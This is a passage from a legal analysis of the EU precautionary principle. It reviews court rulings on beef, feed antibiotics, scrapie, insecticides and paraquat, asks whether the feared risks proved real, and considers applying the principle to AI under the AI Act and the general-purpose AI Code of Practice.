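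The Commission needed only a basic comparison. In the neonicotinoid case it relied on a note of 21 January 2013 to the responsible commissioner. An annex gave the main results of an industry study on how a ban would affect the economy, jobs and the environment, and mentioned calls for a total ban from environmental groups and in a study for the European Parliament. Bayer dismissed this as a summary in four bullet points. The General Court accepted it, holding that an authority needs neither a formal report nor a precise calculation, because under uncertainty many of the figures are unknown. It is enough if the authority has actually acquainted itself with the likely effects, good and bad, and taken them into account (paragraph 460).

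The Commission also noticed that Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had suspended some uses of the neonicotinoids without reporting any harm to farming or the environment. Syngenta objected that "if one does not look one will not find". The objection is fair, because governments may not report a fall in harvests unless asked. The judges nevertheless held that the Commission could rely on the lack of reports, since it had discussed the restrictions with the governments several times that spring. The judges added that governments could authorise a banned insecticide for up to 120 days if farmers had no other way to deal with a pest.

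A few paragraphs in an internal note helped to save restrictions on about 100 crops, while the court struck down the fipronil restrictions because the Commission had made no such comparison. Bozzini and Stokes point out that the Commission now sets itself a higher standard than the judges did. Its 2017 internal guidance calls for a proportionate impact assessment for every decision that invokes the precautionary principle.

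The 2021 appeal judgment makes the fipronil ruling look less secure. The Court of Justice noted that the pesticides regulation itself requires only a risk assessment, and it rejected Bayer's complaint "even assuming" that the Commission had a separate duty to analyse the consequences. The Court did not overrule the fipronil judgment, which was not before it, but a company relying on that judgment now has to argue that the duty exists, at least under the pesticides regulation. An authority would still be unwise to skip the analysis, because it may need one to show that its measure is proportionate.

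### Proportionality when the facts are unknown

A court cannot precisely weigh the benefit of a ban when nobody knows how much harm the ban will prevent. In the BSE ruling, the Court of Justice hardly weighed the costs. In later judgments, the courts deal with this difficulty mainly by asking whether each restriction is reasonably connected to the suspected danger and whether a milder measure would clearly have been enough.

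The neonicotinoid restrictions covered spraying on leaves, although the Commission had asked EFSA to assess only treated seeds and granules. The judges held that the Commission could restrict a use EFSA had not assessed if it could reasonably assume that the risks were similar. The Commission gave two explanations of how spraying might endanger bees. The first was that the insecticide moved down through the plant from the leaves, but the judges found the studies on both sides too weak to support this. The second was that spray fell on the soil, where the roots absorbed it and spread it through the plant. The judges considered this a reasonable basis for the restriction.

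Bayer challenged the ban on non-professional use by citing a survey to show that most users read the labels on pesticides. The judges found that 34 per cent read them only sometimes or never. They upheld the ban, since these insecticides are highly toxic to bees and nobody inspects private gardens. They upheld it even for indoor plants, reasoning that some people would be tempted to use an indoor product outside. This is the weakest part of the judgment on proportionality, because neither side had proved how often such misuse happens, and the same reasoning could support a ban on many products that are safe when people follow the instructions.

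The Court of Justice applied the precautionary principle to the movement of people in *Nordic Info* (Case C-128/22, December 2023). In July 2020 Belgium banned non-essential travel to and from countries it had classed as Covid-19 red zones. It also imposed testing and quarantine on arrivals from those countries. Nordic Info, a travel agency specialising in Scandinavia, cancelled its summer trips to Sweden and sued the Belgian state for its losses. A Brussels court asked whether EU law on free movement allowed such a ban.

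The Court held that it did, provided that the rules were clear, precise and non-discriminatory, and that people could challenge them. The ban also had to be proportionate, which the Court examined in three steps.

1. The ban had to be suitable for slowing the spread of the virus, on the scientific knowledge of the time.
2. It had to be necessary, so the Belgian court had to consider whether milder measures, such as masks, distancing or tests, would have worked as well.
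3. Its benefit to public health had to justify the interference with free movement, private and family life, and the freedom to run a business.

Uncertainty about the virus affected all three steps. The Court left the final decision to the Belgian judges but indicated that the ban could well pass. The ban covered only non-essential journeys, and it depended on a classification that the government could change as infections rose or fell. These limits matter because a government that cannot measure the benefit of a restriction can still reduce its burden by making exceptions and ending it promptly.

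### The duty to review

A measure that was lawful when the authority adopted it may become unjustified as knowledge grows. In 2006 the Court of Justice explained the duty to review in another BSE case, *Agrarproduktion Staebelow* (Case C-504/04). A German farm had to cull healthy cattle because they belonged to the same group as an infected animal. The Court upheld the rule, but added that if new information changes the perception of a risk, or shows that less restrictive measures can contain it, the EU institutions, especially the Commission, must see that the rules are adapted.

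The General Court noted in the neonicotinoid case that an authority does not need to prove a product is harmless before relaxing a restriction on it. If such proof were required, few provisional measures would ever end.

The duty to review also helps an authority defend a measure adopted on incomplete data. In the neonicotinoid regulation, the Commission promised to begin reviewing new scientific information within two years. The judges relied on that promise when they rejected the companies' demand for more time, because research that came too late for the original decision could still influence the review. A review can also lead to tighter restrictions. In May 2018, less than two weeks after the judgment, the Commission tightened those on imidacloprid and clothianidin.

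Producers may find the duty to review hard to enforce. A review clause requires the authority to look at the evidence again, but the restriction may remain. The judges will also allow the authority much the same discretion the second time. A challenger that wants a change must ask for it expressly, which France failed to do over British beef.

Delay can also benefit a producer, if its product stays on the market while reassessment is delayed. In *Pollinis France v Commission*, decided by the General Court in November 2025, a French environmental group challenged the Commission's refusal to reconsider an extension of the approval period for the fungicide boscalid. BASF intervened on the Commission's side. The court's official list of subjects in the case includes the delay in renewing the approval and the reasons for that delay, but not the precautionary principle.

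## Can a ban be suspended while the court decides?

The Council banned virginiamycin in December 1998, and Pfizer did not get a judgment until September 2002. Suing does not stop a ban from taking effect, so a company in Pfizer's position can lose its European sales for years before a court decides whether the ban was lawful. Long delays are ordinary at the General Court, where the average case took 26.7 months in 2011, up from 24.7 in 2010, according to its president, Jaeger, in *Proceedings of the General Court in 2011*.

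A company that cannot wait for the judgment may ask for interim relief, a court order suspending the measure until the case is over. Only a court can grant it, whereas the Commission itself may take interim measures under laws such as the AI Act. The legal basis for interim relief is now Articles 278 and 279 TFEU. In *Biogen Netherlands BV v European Commission* (2022), a drug company invoked these articles but failed to persuade the General Court to suspend the authorisation of a medicine.

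To have a ban suspended, applicants must meet three conditions. They need an arguable case, meaning that their legal arguments are too serious for the judge to dismiss without a full examination. The request must be urgent, meaning that the applicant would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable damage before the final judgment. The balance of interests must also favour suspension. The judge considers whether annulling the ban later would undo the damage it had caused, and whether a ban that was suspended and later upheld would still achieve its purpose. When a ban protects health, this comparison usually goes against the producer, because lost sales can be repaid but illness often can't be cured.

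### The British beef ban

The United Kingdom asked the Court of Justice to suspend the export ban on 24 May 1996, the day it brought its main action. The president referred the request to the full court, which refused it seven weeks later. The government wanted to resume all exports except meat and bone meal and beef from older cattle that were not in a new quality scheme. Failing that, it asked for smaller concessions, such as permission to export to non-member countries, or to export cattle born after 1 May 1996 whose mothers had no confirmed or suspected BSE.

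In its *Order of the Court* (1996), the Court of Justice said that it could not wholly rule out some of Britain's legal arguments, and that the ban on exports to non-member countries raised complex questions. But the Commission had serious arguments too.

To show urgency, the government said that exports of cattle, beef and related products were worth over 840 million ecus in 1995 and that the sector helped keep some 500,000 people in work. It feared losses of more than 1.2 billion ecus a year and an immediate threat to about 55,000 jobs. A member state may rely on the losses of a whole industry because it is responsible for the national economy.

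The judges accepted that the damage was severe and that some of it might be irreparable, but they were not satisfied that the ban had caused it. Demand had collapsed a week earlier, when SEAC and the British government announced the likely link to the human disease, and several countries had closed their markets before the Commission acted. The Community was also compensating the industry. The government replied that in some countries only the ban was now keeping British beef out. The judges did not look at those countries individually and said only that nobody could assume demand would have recovered without the ban.

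The judges would have refused to suspend the ban even if the government had proved irreparable damage. The new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease killed patients within months of diagnosis, and if people caught it because the judges had suspended the ban, a later judgment in the Commission's favour could not help them. The judges wrote that there could be "no hesitation", since exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation of the disease.

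The judges described the evidence more firmly in this order than in the final judgment of 1998, where they called the link possible in some places and probable in others. The order gives health "paramount importance", but it concerned a fatal disease with a probable cause. One could reasonably expect a different balance if the danger were more remote.

### Pfizer and Alpharma

Three years later, the balance came out the same way on much weaker evidence. On 30 June 1999, the president of the Court of First Instance refused both Pfizer's and Alpharma's requests to suspend the ban on their products, which took full effect the next day.

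He did not decide when an authority may withdraw an antibiotic as a precaution. The companies and the Council disagreed fundamentally on this, and he thought the question needed a more thorough examination than interim proceedings allow. The companies failed on the other two conditions.

According to the Court of First Instance (1999), the president would have considered suspension justified only if the ban could endanger the companies' existence or irreparably harm their market shares. He was not persuaded that Pfizer would have to close its factory at Rixensart in Belgium, or Alpharma its plant in Oslo. Both could keep making the antibiotics for sale outside the Community. He also considered how much the two products contributed to each company's turnover, and noted that the ban was not definitive, since it was due to be re-examined before the end of 2000.

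The threshold is so high because judges do not normally treat a purely financial loss as irreparable if the company can obtain compensation later. The Court of First Instance added in Alpharma's case that an applicant can show urgency only through damage to its own interests. Losses to others, such as farmers who use the product, count only when the judge balances the interests. This puts a large company with many products in a poor position. A small firm that sells only the banned product has a better chance of showing that it would not survive until the judgment, and a government can rely on a whole industry's losses, as the United Kingdom did.

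In assessing the balance of interests, the president reasoned that resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people, that he could not rule out an increase in resistance in human medicine, and that the consequences would be very serious if it happened. This would be a weak reason for a permanent ban, but it is easier to accept from a judge who has to rule within months and is deciding only which risk to run in the meantime.

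Pfizer appealed (Case C-329/99 P(R)), and the president of the Court of Justice upheld the order. The ban therefore remained in force throughout the proceedings, and the final judgment confirmed it.

Companies do sometimes persuade the first judge to suspend a ban. In October 2000 the president of the Court of First Instance suspended a Commission decision withdrawing obesity drugs, at the request of the Austrian company Gerot Pharmazeutika, as the Court of Justice recorded when the Commission appealed. The Commission's main new objection to those drugs was that they did not work well enough. In a similar appeal, *Commission of the European Communities v Cambridge Healthcare Supplies Ltd* (2001), the president of the Court of Justice explained that the rules on a medicine's efficacy, harmlessness and quality all serve to protect public health. On that view, the Commission can cite public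 health against a drug that is merely ineffective.

Authorities that ask for a suspension must also show urgency. After the drug companies won *Artegodan* in November 2002, the Commission asked for that judgment to be suspended while it appealed. The president of the Court of Justice found no urgency in *Commission of the European Communities v Artegodan GmbH and Others* (2003).

### When France asked for the stricter rule

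In July 2007 France asked the Court of First Instance to suspend a Commission regulation, arguing that it protected people too little. The regulation relaxed the controls on scrapie, a sheep and goat disease related to BSE. Until then, when inspectors found a case, the authorities had to destroy the whole flock except genetically resistant sheep. Since 2005 laboratories had run a second test on each case to tell scrapie from BSE. Under the new rules, if that test excluded BSE, a government could allow the rest of the flock to be used for human consumption, or let the farmer keep it under surveillance for two years.

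The Commission now relied on the limit that *Pfizer* had set for authorities. It argued that the precautionary principle did not apply because the danger of people catching scrapie was "purely hypothetical", and that France was demanding zero risk. Laboratories had run the second test on 2,377 sheep and 339 goats without finding BSE.

In the Court of First Instance's *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (2007), Judge Vilaras, standing in for the president, thought France had a serious case. EFSA had found no evidence linking scrapie to human disease, but added that nobody could yet rule out transmission to humans of animal diseases of this type other than BSE. It also wrote that the second test appeared reliable but that nobody could assume it was perfect. When the Commission summarised this opinion in the regulation, it left out both reservations and changed "appear"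 to "are". Vilaras emphasised this error, which a judge can spot without taking sides on the science.

The judge also doubted the reliability of the tests at slaughter. They examined brain tissue, which the infection reaches late. The French food safety agency estimated that they missed about half of the infected sheep in infected flocks. The Commission cited an EFSA estimate of only 0.3 to 0.5 cases of BSE per 10,000 sheep slaughtered. France answered that the Community had about 67 million sheep, which at that rate would mean roughly 2,000 to 3,350 infected animals.

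To establish urgency, France had to show that damage was sufficiently probable and prove the facts behind that probability. It did not have to show that anyone would certainly fall ill. Its agency had roughly estimated that under the new rules at least 1,000 significantly infected French carcasses would have entered the food supply in 2006. Vilaras accepted that the danger from scrapie was only potential, but regarded the danger from undetected BSE as real.

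The balance of interests clearly favoured suspension, because it would only delay the new rules, while meat already eaten could not be recalled. The Commission argued that farmers would report the disease more readily if they did not have to lose the whole flock. Vilaras called this advantage "purely hypothetical" and said that where a party invokes a serious risk to health, the judge "will almost inevitably lean in favour of protecting public health". On 28 September 2007 he suspended the relaxed rules until the final judgment.

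The Commission asked EFSA for clarification and in June 2008 adopted a new regulation that kept essentially the same relaxations. France challenged it too, and on 30 October 2008 the president of the court suspended the relevant provisions again, according to the *Commission Decision of 24 September 2009 concerning interim protection measures*.

France lost the main case in September 2011, when the General Court held that the Commission had not breached the precautionary principle (Agence Europe, *Commission regulation on combating TSE is valid*, 2011). The Court of Justice dismissed France's appeal in July 2013. It found no manifest error in the Commission's assessment of the risk to people and confirmed that the Commission has a duty to adapt the rules to new knowledge (Agence Europe, *Encephalopathy decision goes against France*, 2013).

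The stricter rules had meanwhile applied for most of four years, and some farmers presumably destroyed flocks they could lawfully have kept or sold for meat. Vilaras had expected only a slight postponement. The judges kept the stricter rule each time, by refusing suspension in 1996 and 1999 and by granting it in 2007. Keeping the stricter rule is sensible during a few months of uncertainty, but if it turns out to have been unnecessary, producers lose more the longer the case lasts. There is no sign in the orders that the judges made much allowance for this.

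France could not use its interim victory to add its own restrictions. In February 2009 it banned imports of milk products from flocks with scrapie, after EFSA found that ewes could pass the disease to lambs through their milk. The Commission considered the risk to people extremely low and ordered France to suspend the ban until the court had decided the main case. France did not comply, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice found it in breach, according to Agence Europe's *Scrapie* (2013).

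### Can a company recover its losses?

A company that fails to get a ban suspended but later has it annulled can sue the EU for damages under Article 340 TFEU. Under the Court of Justice's test in *Bergaderm* (2000), the institution must have broken a rule meant to give individuals rights, the breach must be "sufficiently serious", and it must have directly caused the loss. If the institution had discretion, a breach is sufficiently serious only if it manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of that discretion, but a simple infringement may be enough if it had little or none.

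Artegodan's claim for damages over its obesity drug shows how demanding this test is. The company had won the annulment mainly because the Commission lacked the power to act. But the rules that divide powers between the EU and its member states exist to maintain that division, not to protect companies, so breaking them does not by itself make the EU liable to a company. The Commission had also broken the rules on when an authority may withdraw a medicine, which do protect companies. In 2010, however, the General Court held that this breach was not sufficiently serious, because the legal and factual questions were complex and the Commission had little precedent to guide it.

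A precautionary ban will nearly always involve complex facts and wide discretion, so most claimants will face the same difficulty. Causation is another obstacle, because if a court annuls a ban over a skipped procedural step, the authority can argue that it would have adopted the same ban even if it had taken that step, and so the mistake caused the company no loss. A company also has no property right in its market share, which the EU courts treat as a momentary position that it may lose when circumstances change.

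These rules make the 1999 orders harder to defend. The president refused to suspend the ban partly on the ground that a company can recover a financial loss later, but a company that wins its case may well recover nothing. The priority given to health is enough to justify refusing suspension in most cases, and the prospect of compensation adds very little to that justification.

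## Were the risks real in hindsight?

Later discoveries cannot make a protective measure lawful or unlawful, but they help show how often acting early is a mistake. A measure against a real danger can still be a mistake if the danger was much smaller than feared or the measure did little to reduce it.

### BSE

The link between BSE and human disease, which the Court of Justice called a possibility in 1998, was real. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports that molecular and animal studies soon confirmed BSE as the source of the new human illness, now called variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD).

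Nobody could say how many people variant CJD, the human form of BSE, would kill. In January 1997 the epidemiologist Simon Cousens and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that cases could eventually total anywhere from 75 to 80,000. Roberts and colleagues describe the worst forecasts more mildly, as "many hundreds or thousands", and attribute the wide range to a lack of data.

The actual toll was near the bottom of that range. The UK's surveillance unit for the disease, NCJDRSU (2025), identified 178 definite or probable cases by the end of 2023. Its *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK* (2025) records 23 deaths by the end of 1997, a few months before the Court upheld the export ban, and a yearly peak of 28 in 2000. The last known British patient died in 2016. *Variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease surveillance in Spain, 1993–2021* (De Pedro-Cuesta, García López and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide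 total at 233 deaths, one more than the 232 cases Roberts and colleagues count.

Forecasters were still too pessimistic after the peak. Garske and Ghani (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, expected a second, smaller peak of about 11 cases a year, with a plausible range of 1 to 65. Only 13 people in the UK died of the disease after 2008.

The last restrictions from the export ban ended only in 2006. The British government had expected losses of more than 1.2 billion ecus a year, partly from a collapse in demand that the ban did not cause.

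The death toll cannot show whether the ban was needed. In the model that Roberts and colleagues fitted to the British cases, people fell ill an average of about 12 years after infection. Most of those who died around 2000 had therefore been infected in the late 1980s, long before the ban. People infected by beef eaten after March 1996 would typically have fallen ill in 2008 or later. There were very few such cases, which is what one would expect either if the controls worked or if there was little left for them to prevent.

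The export ban was one of several controls, alongside Britain's own rules on offal, feed and older cattle. Roberts and colleagues credit the controls on food with essentially eliminating the risk of a large new outbreak, but it is impossible to tell from the number of cases how much the export ban added. The ban was meant to protect people abroad, where 54 of the 232 cases occurred, 28 of them in France. Roberts and colleagues attribute most of the foreign cases to contaminated beef, either imported or eaten while travelling. So beef could carry the disease across borders, but these cases do not show how dangerous British exports would have been under the stricter rules of 1996.

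The best argument that the ban went too far is that people may be hard to infect, in which case weaker controls might have been enough. Nearly all the patients tested had the same variant of one gene. About 40 per cent of people of European ancestry carry that variant, and only about one in 100,000 of them developed the disease. But the low rate also depends on how much infected meat people ate, which the controls reduced, and in 1996 SEAC did not know how easily the disease passed from cattle to humans.

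Some uncertainty remains. Surveys of stored tissue found abnormal prion protein, the sign of infection, in roughly one British appendix in every 2,000 to 4,000, far more than the number of patients would suggest. But the same protein turned up in samples from before 1980, before anyone had recorded BSE, so it is unclear what the surveys detected. Roberts and colleagues estimate a 48 per cent chance that the UK will have no further cases, and up to 65 more cases on pessimistic assumptions. They suggest that the government reconsider some older precautions, such as single-use surgical instruments for medium-risk operations.

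### Antibiotics in animal feed

Denmark has the best records of what happened after farmers stopped using antibiotics to make animals grow faster. It banned virginiamycin in January 1998, and by the end of 1999 its farmers had given up all growth promoters, including several that the EU still allowed. The Danish results therefore reflect a broader change than the EU ban that Pfizer and Alpharma challenged.

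Resistance in farm animals fell sharply after farmers stopped using antibiotic growth promoters. An international panel reported in WHO's *Impacts of antimicrobial growth promoter termination in Denmark* (2003) that 60 to 80 per cent of *Enterococcus faecium* samples from chickens were resistant to certain growth promoters, including drugs of virginiamycin's class, while farmers were using them. Afterwards, 5 to 35 per cent were resistant. For virginiamycin itself, The Pig Site's *Farm antibiotics and bacterial resistance rates in food animals* reports a fall from more than 66 per cent in 1998 to less than 40 per cent in 2000.

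*Relations between the consumption of antimicrobial growth promoters*, a study of Danish chicken flocks, estimated that the chance of a sample resisting a given growth promoter fell below 20 per cent within three to five years of its last use. That is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in *Alpharma*, which relied on the experts' view that resistance was "virtually irreversible". The ban worked better than the experts had expected, but a year's delay would probably have done less harm than the court assumed.

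The experts were partly right, because resistance can persist at low levels. After the EU banned avoparcin, a growth promoter related to the hospital drug vancomycin, standard monitoring found that vancomycin resistance in enterococci dropped from 80 per cent to 2 per cent between 1995 and 2010. But according to *Benefits and risks of antimicrobial use in food-producing animals*, more sensitive tests still found resistant bacteria in 47 per cent of samples of chicken droppings 15 years after the ban.

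In pigs, vancomycin resistance barely changed in the first years after the avoparcin ban. Hammerum, Heuer and colleagues (2007) explain in *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program* that the bacteria carried the genes for resistance to vancomycin and to tylosin, another growth promoter, on the same mobile piece of DNA. While farmers kept using tylosin, bacteria with both genes had an advantage. Vancomycin resistance fell significantly in 1999 and 2000, after tylosin use had dropped. This supports the Council's decision to withdraw four antibiotics together, since a ban on one drug can fail if the use of another preserves the same resistant bacteria.

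The evidence about people is much weaker. The WHO panel had only two small studies of healthy Danish volunteers. Resistance to Synercid, the hospital drug that the virginiamycin ban was partly meant to protect, fell from 7 of 24 *E. faecium* samples in 1996 to none of 19 in 2002. But over the same period, resistance to erythromycin in a related species rose from 8 of 97 samples to 10 of 27. The panel thought vets might have caused this by treating more sick pigs with tylosin, and noted that erythromycin is not very important for treating such infections.

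Hammerum and colleagues also report that experiments had shown enterococci exchanging genes in mouse and human intestines. These results go further than the rat study that Denmark presented in 1998. So the route from farm to patient was real, but the size of the danger is still uncertain. Denmark had few patients with infections linked to growth promoters, both before and after it stopped using them. The panel found that the country had reduced a reservoir of resistance genes, but it did not find that illness or deaths had fallen as a result.

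Alpharma's warning about sick animals and stronger drugs partly came true in pigs. Young pigs had more diarrhoea, grew more slowly and died more often after weaning. In a study of selected herds, treatment of these pigs rose from about 0.8 to 1.5 daily doses a month. Vets prescribed more tetracyclines, penicillins and macrolides, all of which doctors also use, but not more cephalosporins or fluoroquinolones. The increase was temporary in older pigs. Chickens had few problems, largely because farmers continued to give them ionophores, which doctors do not use.

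Whether vets made up for the ban by prescribing more depends on which earlier year is used for comparison. *Restrictions on antimicrobial use in food animal production* reports that treatment of sick animals roughly doubled between 1996 and 2003. The WHO panel compared 2000 and 2001 with 1994, an earlier peak, and found about the same amount of treatment. Both sources report that total use fell, because farmers had previously fed antibiotics to most pigs and chickens for most of the animals' lives. The total dropped from about 206 tonnes in 1994 to 94 tonnes in 2001. It was 87 tonnes in 2024, according to DTU National Food Institute's *DANMAP 2024 shows low resistance in Danish chicken meat* (2025).

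The WHO panel estimated that the change cost farmers about one euro per pig, or just over 1 per cent of production costs, and nothing overall for poultry. The estimate leaves out some of what farmers spent on adapting their buildings and methods, which may have been substantial for some of them. Even so, Danish pork production kept growing.

*The European ban on growth-promoting antibiotics and emerging consequences* (2003), a review in the *Journal of Antimicrobial Chemotherapy*, was much more critical. According to eFeedLink's *EU Ban on Antibiotic May Be Bad for Animal Health* (2003), the reviewers thought the bans had harmed animals and done little for people. The review followed a meeting sponsored by Elanco Animal Health, a veterinary drug company, which is a reason to read it with care. But its point about human health is hard to dismiss, since the Danish data show no clear benefit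 to patients. The ban's supporters can reply that it was meant to keep hospital drugs working, and that if it succeeded, the results would look much the same as if the danger had never existed.

### Insecticides and bees

The EU restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides in 2013 based on an incomplete risk assessment. In February 2018 EFSA published new assessments that drew on much more research. It concluded that most uses of the three insecticides posed a risk to honeybees, bumblebees or solitary bees, although it rated the risk as low for some combinations of crop, species and route of exposure.

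These findings support the Commission's original concern, but they are predictions, made by comparing the doses bees are likely to receive with the doses known to harm them. They do not measure whether bee colonies recovered after 2013, so they are better evidence that the danger was real than that the restrictions reduced it.

### How many false alarms?

Three cases are too few to show how often precaution goes wrong, and companies usually go to court over the most disputed measures. The European Environment Agency looked more broadly in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of cases in which governments had ignored signs of danger. The editors also asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

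The second volume, from 2013, returned to the subject in Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The chapter builds on Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from four publications.

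A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent) that the risk did not exist. Findings from international scientific panels took priority, then those from national bodies, and individual journal articles counted only if neither had reviewed the subject.

| Judgement | Cases | Example |
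|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were all American. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine, and some died as a result. In 1977 regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now think the mechanism is irrelevant to humans. The third case was officials' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and the fourth was a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Only the saccharin and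 irradiation cases are much like the restrictions that EU courts review.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Their strongest evidence is that many of the critics' favourite examples, such as acid rain and ozone depletion, turned out to be real dangers. They found four false alarms among 88 cases, but this is not the failure rate of precautionary measures, because the list is a collection of complaints rather than a representative sample, and 11 cases involved no measure at all. Counting only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms gives a rate of one in eight, which is also unreliable but less reassuring than four in 88.

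Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers called many risks real without evidence of actual or potential harm. In his view, they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, or a statistical association as proof of cause. A risk that does not exist could be counted as real this way. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they stand by the main finding.

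The test for a false alarm is also very hard to meet, because scientists can seldom show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. A needless ban on a chemical would therefore usually end up among the 32 unsettled cases, which include genetically modified organisms.

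BSE fits none of the categories well. It killed people, but far fewer than many had feared, and nobody can say whether a narrower ban would have protected the public equally well. Researchers who check only whether a risk existed will miss measures that were too severe or lasted too long. Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms may do less lasting damage than missed dangers, because regulators can quickly notice and correct over-regulation. But the beef restrictions took ten years to disappear, which is a reason to doubt that regulators will always be quick.

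## Does the principle extend to AI, and can it require action?

The measures described so far all dealt with physical dangers, such as infected meat, toxic chemicals or a spreading virus. An AI model is software, and the harm it does often depends on how people use it. No EU court appears to have decided whether the precautionary principle covers AI. If it does, the principle may only allow the authorities to act, or it may sometimes require them to.

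### From physical products to software

The best argument against extending the principle to AI is that the treaty mentions precaution only under environmental policy. When the EU legislature wanted to apply it in other fields, it often said so, as in the General Food Law and the pesticides regulation. The case law also developed around substances and infections. The Commission's four steps of risk assessment include determining at what dose a hazard does harm and how much of it people consume, and neither has an obvious equivalent for a language model.

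The argument for extending the precautionary principle to AI starts from *Artegodan*, where the judges reasoned that the EU institutions must protect health, safety and the environment in all their spheres of activity. More specifically, the General Court of the European Union repeated in *Pollinis France v European Commission* (2025), a pesticide case, that the principle also applies when the institutions protect human health through internal-market measures. The AI Act is mainly internal-market legislation, and its first article lists a high level of protection of health and safety among its purposes.

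The definition that the courts have used since the BSE cases also supports applying the principle to AI. It refers to uncertain risks to human health without specifying their cause. If a model helped somebody release a dangerous pathogen, the victims would be just as ill as if they had eaten contaminated food. It is hard to see why the authorities should need more proof to act against the model than against the food.

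The argument is weaker for some of the AI Act's other purposes, which include protecting fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Artegodan* refers to health, safety and the environment. A court would have to extend the principle to cover a model that might discriminate against job applicants or mislead voters.

The lack of a measurable dose makes it harder to show a risk from AI, but it matters less to whether the principle covers AI. The danger from feed antibiotics also depended on a long chain of events between the farm and the patient, and the judges in *Pfizer* did not require a figure for the risk. The case for extending the principle to AI seems stronger than the case against, at least on health and safety.

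### The wording of the AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act does not appear to mention the precautionary principle in its articles or recitals. Judges could probably still use the principle to interpret the Act, because general principles of EU law can guide the interpretation of legislation that never names them. But the omission makes it harder to argue that the legislature wanted precaution to override the Act's conditions. Given the ruling on Italy's maize ban, judges would probably apply those conditions as written.

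The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does mention the principle. The Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, opens with ten recitals, one headed "Precautionary Principle". In it, companies that sign the Code recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly for systemic risks (large-scale risks specific to the most capable models) where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". They therefore accept that identifying such risks should involve "the extrapolation of current adoption rates and research and development trajectories".

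The first half of this recital closely resembles the EU's official summary of the principle, but the recital's conclusion is much narrower. Incomplete data can justify taking a product off the market under the summary, while under the Code they are only a reason for companies to consider where the technology is heading when they list the risks. The Code is also voluntary, as its chairs emphasise in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, and the chairs expected its rules on systemic risk to concern only about 5 to 15 companies. Commitments by those companies cannot give the Commission a power that it lacks under the AI Act.

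The recital could still matter in a dispute. A company that has accepted trends as evidence would find it awkward to dismiss a risk as hypothetical only because no existing model has caused the harm. Another recital is arguably more precautionary, although it does not use the word. It states that companies will often need at least state-of-the-art safety measures "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by less advanced means, so the company has to resolve the doubt. But Samwald and colleagues also require the effort to be proportionate to the risk.

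### Paraquat: an approval that protected too little

In the BSE judgments, the institutions "may" act under uncertainty, but other judgments use stronger language. As *Fact or Fiction* points out, the judges in *Pfizer* held that a public authority "can be required to act" before any harm appears. In France's scrapie case, they held that an institution "is bound" to take provisional measures once a risk exceeds the level that society accepts. But the authority itself sets that level. France lost because the judges considered the remaining risk very low and let the Commission accept it.

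In *Pollinis*, the General Court of the European Union tied the duty to authorities' "exercise of the powers conferred on them" by the relevant rules. The principle can therefore affect how an authority must use its powers, but it does not create new ones.

Sweden showed that a challenger can use the principle to attack weak protection. In 2003 the Commission added the weedkiller paraquat to the EU's list of permitted pesticide ingredients. Scientists suspected that exposure might reduce people's ability to absorb oxygen and cause skin cancer or Parkinson's disease, and they knew that paraquat could kill hares and birds. The Commission and its scientific committee thought that workers would be safe if they followed the recommended practices, and that precautions in the field would reduce the danger to animals to an acceptable level.

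Sweden relied on studies from Guatemala and France in which workers' exposure to the pesticide paraquat had exceeded the maximum that EU law set for people handling it. The judges held that solid evidence which reasonably raises doubts about a substance's safety is in principle enough to justify refusing approval, even if the science remains uncertain. To approve the substance with restrictions, the Commission had to establish beyond reasonable doubt that the restrictions would make its use acceptable.

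The Commission had not done so. According to IEEP (2007), an environmental policy institute, the judges found that studies the Commission relied on covered only two of the fourteen authorised uses. There was also too little evidence that the proposed measures would protect hares and ground-nesting birds. In July 2007 the Court of First Instance (2007) annulled the directive that had authorised paraquat.

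In *Artegodan*, solid evidence that raised reasonable doubts would have allowed an authority to withdraw a medicine. In the paraquat case, the same kind of evidence prevented an authority from approving a pesticide. Sweden's case was easier to make because the legislation set a numerical limit, so the judges did not have to decide how much exposure was too much.

Sweden also benefited from the system of prior approval. A company cannot sell a pesticide in the EU unless the authorities have approved its active ingredient, so the judges could remove the legal basis for selling paraquat just by annulling the approval. The AI Act does not require such approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. Somebody who thought a model too dangerous would usually have no approval to challenge, and would have to challenge the Commission's failure to intervene instead.

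### Blaise and the duty to look for danger

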